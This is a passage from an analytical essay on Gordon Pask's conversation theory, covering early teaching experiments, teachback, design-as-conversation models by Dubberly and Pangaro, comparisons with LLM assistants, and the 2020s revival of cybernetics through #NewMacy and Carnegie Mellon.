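| Material | Condition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed text, about an hour and a half | Matched | 29.5 out of 30 |
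| Programmed text, about an hour and a half | Mismatched | 13.7 out of 30 |
| Probability theory on CASTE | Matched, fixed strategy | 61 out of 100 |
| Probability theory on CASTE | Mismatched, fixed strategy | about 31 out of 100 |
| Probability theory on CASTE | Student's free choice | 52 out of 100 |
| Probability theory on CASTE | System adapts to student | 96 out of 100 |

The matched and mismatched groups had eight students each, and the other two had ten. The differences between groups are very large for educational research. Scores within each group varied so little that the weakest matched student must have outscored the strongest mismatched one, both on the text and on CASTE.

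Teachback made a large difference too. Students who had to explain and justify what they had learned later averaged more than 25 out of 30 on a retention test. Those who went through a similar routine but only had to give correct answers averaged 16.

The highest score in the table came when CASTE went beyond matching and built up a picture of the student, recommended suitable steps and kept the student's uncertainty within limits. Pask had designed SAKI on similar lines. The result suggests that continual adjustment helped more than sorting students correctly at the start, though ten students are too few to say by how much.

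Reviewers of the wider research on learning styles have been much less enthusiastic about matching teaching to students' styles. *Cognitive/Learning Styles*, a reference page that lists Pask's serialists and holists among its examples, reports few robust links between a student's style and the teaching that suits it. In 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and his colleagues found very few experiments capable of testing the idea, and several of those contradicted it.

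It is less clear that this settles the matter for Pask. Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004) assessed thirteen models of learning style against minimal criteria, but Pask's was not one of the thirteen. Tilak, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory*, distinguish his strategies from the styles that Pashler's group reviewed. Pask was interested in how a student moves between related ideas, which has little to do with whether the student prefers pictures or words.

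Pask had already narrowed the claim. By 1976 he thought his apparatus produced the sharp split, because it forced students to show that they understood each topic and so locked them into one strategy. He saw a difference of degree in ordinary study. Comprehension learners pick up the overall picture, operation learners pick up rules and details, and versatile learners can do either. He held that understanding any topic takes both skills. He also noticed that some students worked serially because they felt they ought to, even though they were bad at it, and he blamed schools and examinations that favour step-by-step recall.

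The early experiments made the right comparison. They took students whose learning strategies were known and compared those taught in a way that suited them with those who were not. But the groups were tiny, and the experimenters had also written the theory and prepared the material. The results are reasonable evidence that the order of an explanation can ruin it for some people, but they give little support for dividing a school into holists and serialists.

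### Scott's case for a common foundation

Scott has done more than anyone to make the theory readable. *Conversation theory* (2001), his paper on educational technology, explains it for course designers, and his 2021 book leaves out the formal logic and mathematics that put many readers off. But he also wants cybernetics to provide a common foundation for psychology and the social sciences.

The ambition goes back to his student days. In the 1960s, he recalls, most of psychology looked like "a ragbag of disparate topics", taught by people whose assumptions differed so much that they could not talk to one another constructively. Cybernetics gave him one set of ideas that applied to all of it. A learner, a family and a firm each pursue goals, respond to feedback and try to keep themselves going as conditions change.

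Scott uses conversation theory to extend this to society, since a P-individual can be a family or an institution as well as a person. He offers it as an alternative to the theory of Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who held that social systems consist of communications, not people. Scott cannot make sense of Luhmann's slogan that "only communication can communicate" and replies that human beings communicate.

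Scott's evidence that a common language helps comes from a 1995 conference. Physicists, philosophers and artists at the main event struggled to understand one another, and some became distressed. At a symposium on complexity held as part of the conference, about fifty people from nearly as wide a range of fields got on well, and Scott credits their grounding in cybernetics and complex systems. However, people who choose to attend a symposium on complexity probably have a good deal in common already.

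A shared vocabulary also doesn't make an explanation correct. Scott quotes Pask's definition of cybernetics as the art and science of "manipulating defensible metaphors", and Scott's proposal has to meet that standard. Calling a family a P-individual is a metaphor, and to defend it he would have to show something about families that a sociologist without the term would have missed. He makes a better case for using the theory in the classroom, where teachback gives a teacher something definite to do.

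### The unfinished theory

Conversation theory suits a lesson, which has a topic, some rules and a point at which the teacher is satisfied. Most conversations have none of these. Late in his career, much of it at the University of Amsterdam, Pask tried to cover the rest with Interaction of Actors theory. Glanville doubted that Pask ever properly articulated it. Its main statement is the unpublished *Interactions of Actors*, which Pask wrote with his Amsterdam colleague Gerard de Zeeuw. Scott uses the name "conversation theory" for both the early and late work, for simplicity.

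Pangaro and Scott both co-wrote the 2024 paper, which treats the later theory as something designers can use. Tilak and colleagues explain that in a lesson an expert supplies the map of topics beforehand, whereas in everyday interaction the participants build the mesh as they go. They borrow de Zeeuw's example of a traffic jam, in which each driver has ideas about how to get through and the drivers' responses to one another produce a pattern nobody planned.

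Their main application is ThoughtShuffler, a search tool that Pangaro created. A user enters several keywords, and the tool shows passages from Google results in which the words occur together. It also suggests further keywords, and the user can set different collections of passages side by side. The tool has no expert's map, so the links between ideas develop out of the search.

The team asked 39 adults from the United States, the United Arab Emirates and the Caribbean to write an essay about public and private healthcare, using either ThoughtShuffler or Google. The ThoughtShuffler essays contained fewer angry words and more words about morality. Their vocabulary was also more interconnected, with a 28 per cent chance of three-way links between words, against 18 per cent in the Google essays.

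Tilak and colleagues suggest that the tool helped people compare different perspectives. They may be right, but counting words is an indirect way to measure this, and a person can write calmly about healthcare without understanding it. The paper reports no teachback, which was Pask's own test of understanding. The result also does not depend on Interaction of Actors theory, since a tool that sets sources side by side might encourage comparison whatever its designer believed. The paper gives designers a clear way to use the theory's vocabulary, but a successful search tool cannot resolve Glanville's doubt about whether Pask had finished the theory.

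## Pangaro's and Dubberly's view: conversation as a guide to design

Pangaro and Dubberly think that designers who have a clear model of conversation will make better products. They accept Glanville's comparison of designing to conversation, but Glanville thought that conversation theory could explain what designers do and could not improve it. He argued that designing had been a conversation in Pask's sense long before Pask described one, so adding conversation could not make it better.

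### Design as conversation, design for conversation

Glanville's main example is a designer sketching alone. The designer makes a mark, perhaps without any firm intention, then looks at it and sees something new. A line drawn as a wall might suggest a bench, and the next mark follows from the bench. Glanville argues that a conversation needs two roles, but one person can fill both by switching between them. The designer switches between drawing and viewing as friends switch between speaking and listening. Eventually the drawing comes together, which Glanville compares to reaching agreement, or it leads nowhere and the designer starts again.

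This explains well why sketching gives people ideas they did not start with. It is less convincing as an example of Pask's theory, which is largely about checking understanding. A teacher may find a mistake in a learner's explanation, but a designer who sees a bench in a wall hasn't made a mistake.

Pask's own interest in design was different. In 1969 he argued that architect and client should keep talking throughout a project instead of relying on a single written brief. He also held that a building makes sense only together with the people in it, so architects design the system that includes both. In *Why Design Cybernetics?*, Sweeting observes that Glanville concentrated on how designers work and Pask on what they produce.

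In their 2019 chapter *Cybernetics and Design*, Dubberly and Pangaro distinguish design as conversation, in which a team works out its goals by talking, from design for conversation, which creates conditions for other people to do the same. They also call design for conversation second-order design.

The chapter grew out of an exchange with Glanville that began in October 2014 and ended when he died. He had insisted that design knowledge is tacit, meaning that designers have it but cannot put it into words. Dubberly and Pangaro reply that a team building a large system has to state its goals and methods, or the parts will not fit together. They also don't share his enthusiasm for novelty, because they think a design choice has to suit a purpose. They are right about teams, but the designer Glanville describes, who sketches alone, can work without explaining anything.

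Their example of second-order design is the 1967 signage at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, by Benno Wissing and the firm Total Design. Other designers could go on using the system to make signs, so it was never finished. Dubberly and Pangaro admit that it is a very limited platform for conversation. "Conversation" is also a loose term here, since a passenger can't answer a sign. People can build harmful things on an open platform, so openness alone doesn't make a design good. Dubberly and Pangaro take their ethical standard from von Foerster, who said he would always act to increase the total number of choices.

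### Which systems interact?

The architect Usman Haque started the earlier of their two 2009 articles by complaining that designers use "interactive" for things that only react. He argued that a web page that opens at a click is no more interactive than a supermarket door that opens when someone steps on the mat. The rule connecting input to output is fixed in a reaction but can change in an interaction.

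Dubberly, Haque and Pangaro, in *What is interaction?*, build on this by sorting systems into three types:

- A linear system turns input into output and does nothing with the result.
- A self-regulating system has a goal and corrects its own errors, but only something outside it can change the goal.
- A learning system has a second loop that watches how well the first is doing and changes the first loop's goal.

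They then pair the types to get kinds of interaction.

| Pair | Kind of interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | Reacting | A sensor triggers a door motor |
| Linear and self-regulating | Regulating | A hill slows a steam engine, whose governor lets in more steam |
| Linear and learning | Learning | A person works out how a computer behaves |
| Self-regulating and self-regulating | Balancing | A heater and an air conditioner fight over one room |
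| Self-regulating and learning | Managing or entertaining | A person sets an autopilot; a game gets harder as the player improves |
| Learning and learning | Conversing | Two people agree on a goal and how to reach it |

The table is useful for spotting false advertising, but the conversation described in its last row requires more than two learning systems. Dubberly and colleagues acknowledge that one learning system may simply give another orders. In a conversation, each must be free to respond or not, and they must learn from each other. These conditions come from Pask's idea of treating the other as a "you" instead of an "it", and can't be derived by counting feedback loops.

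Pask's machines are hard to place in this scheme. The description of entertaining, in which a system raises the difficulty as skill grows or adds surprises when activity falls, fits SAKI and Musicolour almost exactly. Yet Pangaro calls Musicolour conversational because it had separate feedback for actions and goals. Its drifting threshold could count as a second loop, which would put Musicolour in the last row of the table. The classification depends on how an observer draws the machine. Second-order cyberneticians would expect that, but it makes the scheme less firm than it looks in the table.

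### The steps of a conversation

The second article, Dubberly and Pangaro's *What is conversation?*, turns the last row into steps a designer can follow. One participant opens a channel with a message the other can understand. Both then commit to the exchange, but only while it seems worth its "bio-cost", Dubberly and Pangaro's term for the energy, time, attention and stress involved. The participants construct meaning from topics they already share, and at least one of them changes as a result. They work towards agreement by paraphrasing and comparing, as in Glanville's account. Finally, they may act on what they have agreed.

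Conversations with most software of the time broke down well before agreement, because users could only choose from commands that a programmer had already supplied. Dubberly and Pangaro joke that when a program did anything novel, people reported it as a bug.

Their worked example is buying a mobile phone. The customer asks what is new, how a model compares with a BlackBerry, whether it works in Europe and what that would cost, then says it is suitable and pays. The example leaves out the best part of their model, which is asking the customer to explain the deal back. Without that step, a misunderstanding about the roaming charges could go unnoticed.

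A home thermostat illustrates both models. An ordinary one is self-regulating, and a resident who turns the dial is managing it. If the thermostat detected that the resident turned it down every night and began doing so itself, it would be learning. But it could learn the wrong goal, because the resident might be turning the heat down to lower the bill, not because they want a cold bedroom.

The thermostat could send a message asking which it was. The message should arrive at a reasonable hour and be worth the interruption. If the resident answered that money was the problem, the thermostat could propose heating only the living room after nine, estimate the savings, and wait for the resident to agree. It would then make the change and check later whether the resident was still happy with it.

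Adding sensors would not achieve this. In a talk described in We Make Money Not Art's *Paskian Environments*, Haque imagined a thermostat that also took account of the weather forecast, the colour of people's clothes and the price of oil. With all these inputs, the person who had set the temperature hardly mattered. Haque found an alternative in Pask, who wanted people and machines to converse and wanted to explore what it would mean to agree with a machine.

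The example also shows a limit of the approach. Most people would rather not deal with their thermostat, and the notion of bio-cost allows for this, but Dubberly and Pangaro's article gives no way to measure bio-cost. Their checklist helps a designer ask whether a message is worth sending, but it does not answer the question.

### Tested, taught or built?

Neither 2009 article includes a test of the models, such as a comparison between products designed with and without them. The ThoughtShuffler study comes closest, but it measured patterns of words, not whether users understood more. Pangaro and Dubberly have spread the models mostly by teaching and lecturing.

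Pangaro has also built prototypes. ThoughtShuffler went through three versions in 2012 and 2013, and Streamfully followed in 2014. His 2019 account of how to build conversational software describes a program that divides a web page into passages, scores each for uncertainty, and picks one that offers the reader something new, but not too new. He takes the principles from Musicolour, which responded to repetition, and SAKI, which kept the task at a manageable difficulty. The software is recognisably descended from Pask's machines, but its existence doesn't show that the principles improved it.

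Haque has worked on a larger scale. At the talk he criticised *Legible City*, a well-known 1989 artwork by Jeffrey Shaw in which a visitor pedals a bicycle to uncover information, because the information is fixed. Haque wanted to give a large London building a semi-transparent façade that would respond to people and that they would help design as they used it. In 2008 he extended the idea to buildings that converse with one another and whose inhabitants become their real designers.

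Haque's later work is more about people deciding things together, with technology in a supporting role. In *Writing*, a list of his publications with short summaries, he objects that sellers of "smart cities" treat a city as a problem to solve when somebody has already chosen the goals. He and Ling Tan reported in 2021 that getting people to work together on air quality can help double the impact. In 2024 they used generative AI to reimagine the entrance to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. He describes a 2010 paper on participatory systems as based on "no research other than direct experience".

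### Do machines converse yet?

Dubberly and Pangaro ended their 2009 article on conversation by imagining a search engine designed for conversation and asking who would build it first. Pangaro was still waiting for one ten years later, when he wrote *Conversation is the Heart of Interaction* (2019). There he sorted requests to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, by who decides the goal and who decides the means. Alexa could play news from a named station, where the user decided both, and respond to "some news please", where the user left the means to the machine. Pangaro did not credit it with handling the two harder kinds of request, in which it would discuss the options for a known goal or work out with the user what they wanted.

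That complaint is out of date. Assistants built on large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of it, can ask what someone is in the mood for, suggest a few programmes, explain the differences and change course when the person objects. They also meet most of Pangaro's other tests for a good conversational partner. They follow context, ask useful questions and offer different routes to a goal, and agents can carry out an agreed plan and report back. The 2009 objection to fixed commands no longer holds either, since a user can now request something no programmer listed, and the assistant may write the software to do it. The claim in *What is interaction?* that Google treats a person's thousandth query like the first is also out of date.

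In Pope's *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation*, the linguist Ryan Ka Yau Lai argues that AI models are "trained to produce text, not to converse". But developers also train assistants on exchanges with people, and how a system was trained doesn't settle what it can do. Pope's example of a conversation ChatGPT can't hold is friends chatting on a front porch. Pask was interested in how to test understanding, and a chatbot that is bad at casual chat could still explain a topic and find the error when a learner explains it back.

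Mutual learning is harder to find between a user and an AI assistant, because in Dubberly and Pangaro's model it requires each participant to change internally through experience. An assistant adapts during a conversation and may keep notes for the next one, but its underlying model usually stays the same until the developer retrains it. In this stricter sense the assistant learns little, even if the user learns a great deal.

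Pangaro's demand for transparency also still applies. He wanted an interface to show what it does and why, so that trust could grow. In his example, a recommendation of Luigi's Pizza should come with reasons, such as the price or how the restaurant treats its staff. Assistants now readily give reasons, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the recommendation, and the user cannot see what the company behind the assistant stands to gain.

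In *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro (2020) broadened his attack on AI, accusing "today's AI" of fomenting polarisation, pushing irrelevant products, spreading social bias and surveilling people's lives. Better conversation does not solve these problems and may make the surveillance worse. Pangaro had asked designers what more an interface could learn about its user's context. An assistant with more information about someone's health, work and worries is more helpful, but a company could also exploit that information.

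In September 2025 he showed a slide from 2022 with the words "Today's AI has failed". The same list included science, governance, engineering and psychology as failures, on the grounds that none of them had tamed problems such as inequality and climate change. The claim would be plainly wrong if it were about what AI can do, but as a judgement of society it is so broad that no advance in AI could refute it.

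Pangaro's latest project is more conciliatory. He and his co-curator, Jill Fain Lehman, want cybernetics and AI to learn from each other. In *Re-Braiding Cybernetics & AI Project*, Pangaro (2026) announced the project's launch on 25 March 2026 with an online session called "The Split", about the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" to separate themselves from cybernetics.

In SysCoI's *Rebraiding cybernetics and AI* (2026), Benjamin Taylor, who missed the session and worked from its materials, summarises Lehman's view of how the two fields split: cyberneticians treated humans as one example of a self-organising system, while AI researchers treated them as the one that mattered. Taylor thinks the next sessions, on representation and process, should make more room for power and legitimacy. That would bring them closer to the complaints of Pangaro's that still stand, which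 are mainly about who sets a system's purpose.

### Has cybernetics revived?

Pangaro's main effort to revive the field is #NewMacy, a series of meetings he started in 2020 and named after the Macy conferences of the 1940s and 1950s. In *Conversation, Design, and Wicked Problems*, Pangaro (2020) credits Pickering with calling for a successor to those conferences in 2014. The original conferences were for invited experts, while #NewMacy is an open network supported by the American Society for Cybernetics.

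Pangaro (2025), in *#NewMacy Tour*, counts more than 120 conversations in five years. The count doesn't measure attendance or what participants did next, though he insists that conversation alone is not enough and must lead to action. Fourteen people took part in a 2022 session announced in American Society for Cybernetics' *Becoming NewMacy* (2022). They planned to improvise around an imaginary telephone line offering "Cybernetics-as-a-Service" and then invite the audience to write something poetic. The session sounds enjoyable, but it seems far removed from the work of taming a pandemic. The group has had a steadier presence at the Relating Systems Thinking and Design symposia, where it and the society's members organised full tracks at three successive events, according to RSD's *New Macy*.

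The society's August 2026 conference in Ouro Preto, Brazil, drew a respectable 125 abstracts: 82 papers, 12 posters, 19 artistic works and 12 performances (VanStralen, 2026, *ASC Conference 2026*). Art and performance made up about a quarter of the submissions, which should please Pickering, who called the field a backwater in 2025 partly because it had lost its public sparkle. The number of abstracts doesn't measure attendance, though, and a single year's figure can't show growth.

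The conference did attract newcomers, including a team from Britain's Open University. In *Unlearning AI at ASC 2026*, the team described the society as a community new to them, though one long-time academic partner already belonged to it. They presented a project in which queer artists and AI researchers imagined different kinds of AI, and gave a reading of a 1930 play about a giant mechanical brain in the Sahara.

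Scholars are taking an interest too. In the doctoral thesis *Reclaiming Machine Intelligence* (2022), Temizel identifies a "Paskian school of architectural cybernetics" running from the 1950s to the present. *Can a project survive obsolescence?* (2026) revisits Pask's work on the Fun Palace and a project for Kawasaki. Sweeting describes a resurgence of interest among designers and gives Glanville much of the credit, including for a special double issue of *Kybernetes* in 2007. Sweeting worked on that issue as Glanville's research assistant, so he is not a neutral source, but the range of work he cites supports his account.

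There is less to show in permanent institutions. Pangaro directs the Laboratory for Cybernetics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which opened in January 2025. In its studio course, Engaging Wicked Challenges, students develop a design brief or research proposal. The laboratory also awards a yearly $5,000 prize for designs that increase people's ability to act. The first competition was open only to the university's students and drew 30 entries. In *Mini Symposium 2025 Oct 9*, Pangaro (2025) promised that the laboratory would find future funding, which means it did not yet have it.

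The Re-Braiding project is also modest. According to Pangaro and Lehman (2026), in *Symposium*, two units of Carnegie Mellon fund it, a computational design laboratory and the Posner Center for Special Collections. The project is due to produce an exhibition in 2027. Pangaro earned his own doctorate in a cybernetics department, at Brunel, and a studio course and a student prize are a much smaller base than a department for training successors.

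Teaching may carry the ideas further than the laboratory. Dubberly's autumn 2026 course assigns Pickering's talk, which criticizes the present state of cybernetics, so his students can read that criticism while learning to use cybernetics. But a course can disappear when its teacher retires, and much of the revival depends on Pangaro. In 2025 he was both president of the American Society for Cybernetics and director of the laboratory, and he had already saved the archive and helped rebuild *Colloquy*.

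Younger people are getting involved in cybernetics. In September 2026 the American Society for Cybernetics opened its autumn speaker series with *Cyber-Renaissance*, a session by Micah Nkrumah Ardayfio, an undergraduate in information systems and data analytics at Carnegie Mellon. Pangaro moderated the session, which was about how to resume work that stalled when von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory closed in the 1970s.
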